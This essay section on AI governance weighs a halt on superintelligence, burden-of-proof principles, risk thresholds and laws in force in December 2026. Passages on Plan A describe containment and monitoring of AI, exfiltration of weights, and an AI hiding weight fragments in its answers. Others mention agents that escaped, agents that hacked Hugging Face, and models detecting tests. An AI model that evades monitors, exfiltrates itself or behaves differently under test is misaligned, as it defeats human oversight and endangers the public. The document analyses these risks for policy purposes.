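Plan A takes the opposite approach to algorithms. It makes research public so that no company can keep a dangerous breakthrough to itself. This avoids having to police thousands of researchers, but it also lets anyone with hidden chips use every published breakthrough.

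Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay would weaken it. If a company has already trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to monitor how people use it, which is far more intrusive than monitoring training. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will, and propose starting with smaller steps.

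### Who would end the halt, and on what evidence?

MIRI's treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI suggests that the council might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. MIRI would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. The exact conditions are left open.

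The 2025 version of *An International Agreement*, which includes the treaty text, describes its numbers as best guesses and leaves much of the detail to later annexes. That is normal for a treaty; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements with each country.

Leaving the end of the halt vague is more serious, because it brings back the question of how to control superintelligence, which advocates set aside. To say when a halt should end, they have to say what would count as a good enough control design. Setting that standard is easier than producing the design. The FAA, for example, can set a limit on catastrophic failures without specifying how to build an aircraft's hydraulics. But nobody has yet written an equivalent rule for superintelligence.

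Deciding when to end a halt is particularly difficult for MIRI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first critical try, years of success on weaker systems can't be enough, and the council would need a theory of why the methods will keep working. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who runs Mechanize) and Scher (2025) say progress should resume only with "justified confidence" that it won't cause a catastrophe. They list about 400 open questions, and their table gives "not a complete strategy" as a drawback of a halt.

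Plan A has a fuller answer, at least for AI up to the level of human experts. It relies on control before alignment. The AI systems would work in guarded data centres, monitored by AI from rival companies and countries. People and specially trained hostile models would try to break the security. Alexander says the network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades.

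An engineer can check a claim like that. If the weights come to 10 terabytes, copying them over a line that carries about 130,000 bits a second, roughly the speed of two dial-up modems, would take 20 years. A line that slow might be enough for a research site. A data centre that serves millions of customers sends out far more data, so it would also need a way to stop the AI from hiding pieces of its weights in its answers.

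The policy researcher Séb Krier complained that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true. It has a good case for the early stages, since a ceiling that rises in steps lets people test each generation before they allow the next. But Alexander agrees that the guarded data centres would not hold a superintelligence. By then people would have to rely on alignment work done by earlier systems, and on those systems' own assessment that the work was sound.

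That is the deference argument from the last section, and it has the same weakness, because the advisers may share the faults they are meant to find. The plan is to first use the systems to make themselves more trustworthy, in the hope that they might eventually design a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. This is a sensible research programme, and ten years of it would be much better than none, but it is not yet evidence that anyone will be ready in 2040. Alexander says that if the systems say they need until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

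### What if AI is an ordinary technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a halt would do harm even if it worked. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. They expect AI to change the world over decades too, mostly under human control, and think that superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent.

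They have evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. Failures like this have made hospitals cautious about adopting AI.

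If AI is ordinary in this sense, the main dangers come from people who use it to commit crimes, spread propaganda or exploit others. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from such harms. That often requires making powerful AI more widely available, so that defenders have it too and no company or government controls it alone. A ban that puts the chips under the control of two governments restricts access and concentrates control. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI is normal. They also doubt that policymakers can find a compromise, because some measures that reduce one danger increase the other.

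Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised the same objection to Plan A. One asked what would stop whoever sets the ceiling from abusing that power to create artificial scarcity. Another thought that a halt ten years ago would have deprived biologists of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. MIRI's treaty would exempt a narrow system like AlphaFold, but the reader doubted that its developers could have built it if governments had abruptly halted work on neural networks in general.

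Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, but reply that without it, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power. That won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect anyone to have a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also argue that resilience will sometimes come too late, because an attacker can use a new AI system before defenders have repaired everything it can break.

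A better reply is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own systems, and the hack did not require any hospital or factory to redesign its work around AI. If a company loses control of a much more capable system in its own data centre, its customers' caution will not help. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that no such system is coming, but their evidence about hospitals and electricity does not show that.

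Barnett and Scher separate the halt from an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments stop AI development if they decided to. Both sides could agree to build the switch, even if sceptics do not want to use it. One of the Astral Codex Ten readers, who doubts that AI will take off, offered to support some level of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 percent or unemployment above 20 percent, or if an agent escaped and secretly copied itself elsewhere. Such conditions make the disagreement easier to test. Scher and colleagues would say that growth and unemployment are the wrong signals, because the coalition has to act before anyone trains the dangerous system. A switch would also give governments new powers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about abuse still applies.

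Whether a halt is worth its cost depends on how well it works, as well as on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that ordinary AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine, and that a halt delays this for 20 years, at a cost of 100 million lives. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the halt saves more lives than it costs if

risk of extinction × share of the risk removed × 8 billion > 100 million.

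If the halt removes half the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2.5 percent. If it leaks so badly that it removes only a tenth, the risk has to be above 12.5 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify their treaty. On these made-up figures, that is true if the treaty removes half the risk, but not if it removes only a tenth.

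## Who should carry the burden of proof?

Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends on the probability of catastrophe, and people have to decide what to do before anyone can measure it. In the meantime, either developers have to show that a superintelligence would be safe, or the people who want to restrict it have to show that it would be dangerous.

### Precaution and permission

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on developers. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weaker version. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment, but it doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in 1998, holds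 that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

The philosopher Max More wrote his proactionary principle in 2004 as a reply to the precautionary principle. He argues that because people's freedom to innovate is valuable, the burden of proof belongs to whoever proposes a restriction. They should count the benefits the restriction would prevent, and propose it only if the possible harm is both serious and reasonably probable. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, took a similar position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems if they come up.

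Thierer's rule suits technologies whose failures leave people able to deal with them, but whether superintelligence is such a technology is in dispute. More's rule covers only harms that are reasonably probable, so it leaves out a small chance of an enormous one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, applied strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing. Slow drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients die waiting for good ones, so a regulator who must avoid all serious risks can neither approve a drug quickly nor hold it back. A halt to AI might likewise lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented, or leave AI development to a secret project. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

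He still supported precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, he suggested giving special weight to avoiding the worst outcome, while also considering the downsides of doing so. Many advocates would accept that, but it doesn't help much when one side fears that going ahead will cause a catastrophe and the other fears that stopping will.

### An FDA for AI

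Max Tegmark and Dean Ball argued about this in November 2025, in the debate Shapira hosted. Tegmark favored precaution and Ball opposed it, but neither took an absolute position. Tegmark said learning from mistakes had been the right approach to fire and to cars, for which lawmakers brought in seat belts and speed limits after people had died. He would keep that approach for AI tools such as self-driving cars. He argued that it fails once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs, which nobody is allowed to buy on the promise of sorting out liability afterwards.

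Ball told him that every top-down system of regulation carries "a high burden of proof", which is close to More's principle. But Ball would not leave dangerous biology to the courts. At the White House, he helped write policies for screening synthetic DNA orders so that companies would not make a pathogen for a customer. He prefers rules at physical chokepoints like DNA synthesis to rules about AI models, which he compares to computers and software in general. Such rules work against a person who needs a laboratory to do harm. They are less use against an AI system that breaks into other computers, because nothing physical has to change hands.

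Ball objected that aviation regulators certify specific properties and don't ask for proof of a negative. The FAA's rules on catastrophic failures show that he is only partly right. Tegmark answered that a regulator needs only the high-level result, such as how many hours an aircraft flies between failures, and can let the company decide how to achieve it. He then overstated his case by claiming that American law requires reactor builders to show a meltdown risk below 1 in 10,000 per year, when that figure is a regulator's goal rather than a legal limit.

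Ball was more persuasive about what happens when a regulator covers a technology that does nearly everything. AI threatens many jobs and businesses, and he expects the people who stand to lose to use any licensing system to block AI. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support such a law, but its results wouldn't worry him because he would expect all nine justices to approve each model. If a panel of union representatives and other interested parties could also consider job losses, however, he would expect it to block good models.

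Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement. Before launch, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that its system would not overthrow the US government. So he and Ball were closer on the question that matters most for extinction than the title of the debate suggests. Lawmakers could address some of Ball's worry by limiting the regulator to a short list of disasters, although a later legislature could lengthen the list.

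Tegmark's requirement is also stricter than he made it sound. Nobody yet knows how to make a good quantitative case that a superintelligence would stay under control. The requirement might be a formality for ordinary models, but for a superintelligence it would amount to a ban until somebody worked out how to meet it. Tegmark would welcome that, but Ball would not, because he thinks that safety research requires building much of the system and that a ban would give some privileged group a monopoly on doing so.

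Biologists have a partial answer to this. They may work on dangerous germs only in laboratories whose precautions match the danger, and Tegmark asked why AI research that could lead to runaway self-improvement should have no such rules. Under similar rules, researchers could build and test risky AI systems in suitable containment before anyone was allowed to sell them. This need not create a monopoly, since dozens of laboratories around the world work at the highest biosafety level. But the approach depends on containment that holds, and the AI agents that escaped in 2026 show that companies' containment is not yet reliable.

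Ball also doubts that a bad rule would be easy to correct. The US Food and Drug Administration expects drug makers to test their products on large groups of patients, and it judges the average results. He argued that this works for diseases that are similar in everyone, but not for cancer, which varies so much between patients that the best treatments may be tailored to each one. An industry now runs these trials and would lose out if the approach changed. Hastily written AI rules could preserve today's ideas about AI in the same way.

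### What happened with thalidomide

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness. He wrongly told Ball that it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, a biography of the official who reviewed the drug, no company ever marketed it in the United States. Kriplen's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births there and more than 10,000 worldwide, so Tegmark's figure is almost 6,000 times too high for the United States and about ten times the worldwide estimate.

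The true story supports his argument better than his own version does. In the 1930s, more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking an untested medicine that contained a chemical relative of antifreeze. FDA's *Part II*, a history of the agency's powers, explains that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to prove a new drug safe before selling it. So when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, it already carried the burden of proof.

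Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for a month when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. In the application, she and two colleagues found mistranslated documents, animal tests that were a poor guide to the drug's effect on people, and doctors' reports that read more like advertisements than studies. Nobody independent of the company had yet linked the drug to birth defects, so Kelsey would have failed to block it if she had needed to prove it dangerous, but she only had to find Merrell's evidence inadequate.

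But the burden was less firmly on the company than this suggests. Kriplen explains that a drug was approved automatically if nobody at the FDA objected within 60 days, so an overworked reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. A similar deadline for AI would let companies benefit from a shortage of qualified inspectors. The law also had a gap before sale. Merrell's drug reached American patients as "investigational" samples that doctors handed out, and some of the 17 births resulted from those samples. An AI law that applied only when a company released a model would have a similar gap, because OpenAI's agents damaged Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI.

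Tegmark also used thalidomide to answer Ball's doubt that any leading company would release a dangerous model. He said the drug's makers would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. Merrell's behaviour was more worrying than this suggests. Its representatives badgered Kelsey and complained to her superiors, and the company did not withdraw its application until four months after the drug came off the German market. People who badly want to sell something can be slow to accept that it is dangerous, even if they mean no harm.

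### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a harder test than the FDA does. It calls for a ban until two conditions are met. The first is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which a company could try to meet with evidence. The second is strong public buy-in, which a drug maker doesn't need before selling a drug. Because this second condition is about consent, a company might satisfy every expert and still be subject to the ban.

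One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the statement asked whether any technology, from fire to the printing press, had ever met both conditions. Probably none did at first. But with most of them, a person who disliked the technology could avoid it or survive its failures. Someone who doesn't want a superintelligence would have to live with the consequences anyway, which is a good reason to ask the public.

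More than 32,000 people had signed the statement by the time Mowshowitz wrote, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, and political figures as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute, which published the statement, found in its own polling that 64 percent of people agreed with it and 5 percent favoured the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95 percent of Americans did not want to race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, including the roughly one third who took neither side.

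The statement leaves open how broad the consensus must be. LeCun and Hinton disagree about the danger, so unanimity is unrealistic. Mowshowitz signed, but he doesn't believe anybody can *prove* a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. By contrast, a permanent ban like the one Bernie Sanders has proposed sets no burden of proof, because no evidence would be enough to lift it.

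### Two ways to be wrong

How low a risk has to be before it is acceptable depends on what each mistake would cost. A government can stop a project that would have been safe, or allow one that ends in disaster. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead leads to catastrophe, C the cost of stopping wrongly and L the loss from proceeding wrongly. Stopping then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and going ahead has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which we can rearrange as

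p > C / (C + L).

Criminal courts use the same reasoning informally. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. In an emergency room, by contrast, doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse than testing a healthy patient.

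If L is 1,000 times C for superintelligence, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. The table compares the thresholds for this ratio and two others with Ball's and Dario Amodei's estimates of the danger. Ball told Shapira that the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people was something like 0.01 percent. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, according to Axios.

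| L as a multiple of C | Stop if the risk is above | On Ball's estimate (0.01%) | On Amodei's estimate (10–25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Go ahead | Stop |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Go ahead | Stop |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | Stop | Stop |

The two men's figures don't cover quite the same events, but they are so far apart that this hardly matters. Tegmark's estimate is further away still. He put the chance of losing control above 90 percent if companies may release a superintelligence with no equivalent of the FDA. He based this partly on a calculation he made with three graduate students, in which the most popular method of control failed 92 percent of the time even in the most optimistic scenario. The calculation is evidence about that method only, and doesn't cover a company that uses several methods or stops when it sees trouble.

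Forgone benefits raise the threshold. On the made-up figures from the discussion of a halt, a 20-year delay leads to 100 million deaths, and extinction would kill 8 billion people. L is then only 80 times C, and the threshold rises to about 1.2 percent. A five-year delay would lead to a quarter as many deaths and lower the threshold to about 0.3 percent. So a halt that people can end early is easier to justify than a permanent one, and Ball's point about regulators who cannot correct their mistakes is a reason to make C larger. People who count future generations would make L much larger, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a delay would not.

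The calculation changes more if the halt is itself dangerous. Suppose that stopping brings a probability *q* of some other catastrophe just as bad. The expected cost of stopping goes up by q × L, and the threshold becomes

(C + q × L) / (C + L).

If L is still 1,000 times C, a *q* of 1 percent raises the threshold from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, and a *q* of 5 percent raises it to 5.1 percent. When L is far greater than C, the benefits of AI barely affect the threshold, which is roughly *q*. Governments should then choose whichever course has the smaller risk of catastrophe, which is Sunstein's objection expressed in numbers.

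This calculation should include Ball's worst fear, that AI could help to produce a state in which a few people control the means of violence, others live off legal privileges, and most have little power over their own lives. He believes a licensing system would make that more likely. If such a state were a tenth as bad as extinction, and licensing raised its probability by 5 percentage points, the increase would count the same as a *q* of 0.5 percent, and the threshold would be about 0.6 percent. Ball's concern would therefore justify accepting several times more risk from AI, but far less than the risk Amodei estimates.

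AI companies also have to explain how they can hold estimates like Amodei's and continue. If *p* is 10 percent and a halt carries no risk of catastrophe, going ahead makes sense only if stopping needlessly would be at least a ninth as bad as the catastrophe. Their usual answer is that if they stop, a less careful company will build the same thing. That would make *q* at least as big as *p*, so one company stopping alone would not reduce the risk. This may be a sound reason for that company to carry on, but it supports a halt that covers all of them, because that would lower *q*.

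The formula does not replace a burden of proof, because people first have to agree on *p*. If the threshold is 0.1 percent and serious people's estimates run from 0.01 to more than 90 percent, neither side can convince the other that the risk is above or below the threshold, so whichever side has the burden loses. It makes sense to give the burden to the side that would do more harm if it won and was wrong. For a system that could cause extinction, that is the developer, provided that the halt can be lifted and doesn't carry a comparable risk of its own. For a system that designs proteins, Thierer's default is better.

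### One in 100 million

Stuart Russell has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. When he gave evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2025, a lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on that risk. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell replied that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. An asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once every 100 million years.

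Russell wants developers to show that they are under the limit before they release a system. In *Stuart Russell statement*, submitted to the US Senate, he said they should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. He wants governments to impose this because he thinks companies can't do it themselves. He believes that the head of each leading AI company would like to slow down, but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and its investors would remove its head. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him calling it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everybody's life.

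Koch, writing in *Germansplaining*, describes a talk in Munich in which Russell set his limit against the 1 in 10 risk that some chief executives acknowledge and concluded that we are off by a factor of 10 million. He was comparing a yearly limit with a total risk. Spread over a decade, a 1 in 10 risk is about 1 in 95 a year, or roughly a million times his limit. Russell also said that people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, but the American goal for damage to a reactor's core is 100 times looser.

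Neither slip affects the asteroid comparison, but nobody chose the risk from asteroids or gains anything from it, and people might reasonably accept more risk from something that cures diseases. Russell's limit, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of killing 8 billion people, is an expected loss of 80 lives a year. By a simple count of lives, a superintelligence that saved more than 80 people a year would justify a higher risk than Russell would permit. If it saved 5 million a year, the break-even yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,600.

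Russell could defend his stricter figure by arguing that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and that most people think it wrong to impose a risk of death on others without asking them, even when the expected benefits are greater. These are good reasons for a limit well below 1 in 1,600, but they don't establish 1 in 100 million specifically. Choosing a limit is partly a moral decision, which an engineer cannot make for everybody. Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 as an example of a limit for widespread loss of control, but they don't specify a period, and they leave the actual number to regulators.

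Ball's estimate would also fail Russell's test. A 0.01 percent chance of doom spread over ten years is 1 in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the limit. It would pass the much looser test of 1 in 1,600, so people who agree with Ball need to settle where the limit should be. People who agree with Evan Hubinger don't, because his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade fails both tests.

### The fear of any frightening story

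In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. He objects to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering. He writes that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule the danger out, let alone with the confidence that such a danger calls for. There are experts on both sides, but Price thinks those who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case, because they would do more damage if they were wrong.

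Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. It isn't clear what in AI corresponds to a flight. It could be a training run, a new model or a year of use, and these would give very different limits.

A bigger worry is that his principle could justify giving in to any sufficiently frightening story. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026 because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives one argument for the institute's work, which is that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than 8 million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but it works just as well for a far-fetched danger.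 Somebody who claims to reduce the risk by only one in a million can still claim to save 8,000 lives on average, and anyone who also counts future generations can make the number as large as they like.

Ball said that people who sit and think about risks tend to exaggerate them, because they imagine the technology changing while society stands still. He thinks people shown today's AI five years earlier would have predicted ruined elections and no software engineers. We should probably discount alarming predictions for this reason. But reducing Amodei's lowest estimate from 10 percent to a threshold of 0.1 percent would take a discount by a factor of 100, and a few mistaken predictions about elections can't justify that.

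Price's slogan is much safer if we set a lower bar for investigating a danger than for banning its source. Investigation takes few resources, so C is small and a low probability is enough to justify it. A ban requires much greater sacrifices and may have dangers of its own, so it needs better evidence. A person who invents a story in which AI kills everyone can also invent one in which a halt kills everyone, perhaps because nobody then stops the next plague. If neither story has any evidence behind it, they cancel out. We need evidence that makes one more likely than the other, such as models that hide what they are doing or a mechanism whose steps researchers can test.

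Price uses the Space Shuttle *Challenger* to show what happens when people put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, and in effect wanted the engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail. The company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

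### Asilomar and the collider

Biologists once took the burden of proof on themselves. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because a modified bacterium might spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. Some experiments required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous had to wait. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared harms did not appear.

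The 1970s pause on recombinant DNA research is a good precedent for a halt that ends when the evidence improves, but it was a much easier case. The pause lasted months, few companies had money at stake, and scientists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that is reliably too weak to escape but still useful for learning about strong ones.

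Each side carried part of the burden of proof in the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider. Before the collider started up in 2008, CERN, the European physics laboratory that built it, had physicists review the fear that its collisions might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years. The Earth's survival could be luck, since nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed, so the physicists also looked at dense stars that would have trapped any dangerous object and that astronomers can still see. In court, the objectors had the burden. They sued in the United States and lost, and an appeals court ruled in 2010 that their fear was too speculative.

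CERN's review is a good example of how to take a frightening story seriously. The physicists investigated, found evidence of safety that did not depend on the collider's design, and went ahead. The physicists' argument might still have contained a mistake, as Ord and colleagues warned, but it rested on a very long natural record. AI companies have no comparable record, because no superintelligence has ever existed anywhere we can observe.

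### The law in December 2026

AI companies began by writing their own rules. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues in *Taking control* (2025) that these rules put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Under policies such as Anthropic's original one, he says, a company may keep building larger models until testers find that one already has a dangerous ability, so a model counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise. He wants companies to give positive evidence of safety before they build the riskiest systems, and an outright ban on systems above a set amount of computing power, except at a single international laboratory.

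His criticism is fair where the tests are weak. Failing to find a dangerous ability is real evidence of safety only if testers searched hard for it. Even a thorough search can fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

The main laws now in place require companies to write such policies and disclose what they do, but do not make them wait for permission.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general models in the EU have had to test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must always consider. Each signatory sends regulators a report on every new model, normally by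 the time of release, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the company decides what counts as acceptable and can release the model without waiting for regulators to respond.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

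New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Like New York's act, Illinois's SB 315 does not require a licence.

Disclosure shifts part of the burden. A company has to state its reasons, and anyone who finds them weak can say so publicly or use them in court. But the company can release its model in the meantime. California officials could not use SB 53 to delay a release, even if they thought the company's safety framework was as poor as Merrell's application. The European Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, but would first have to make the case that the model was dangerous.
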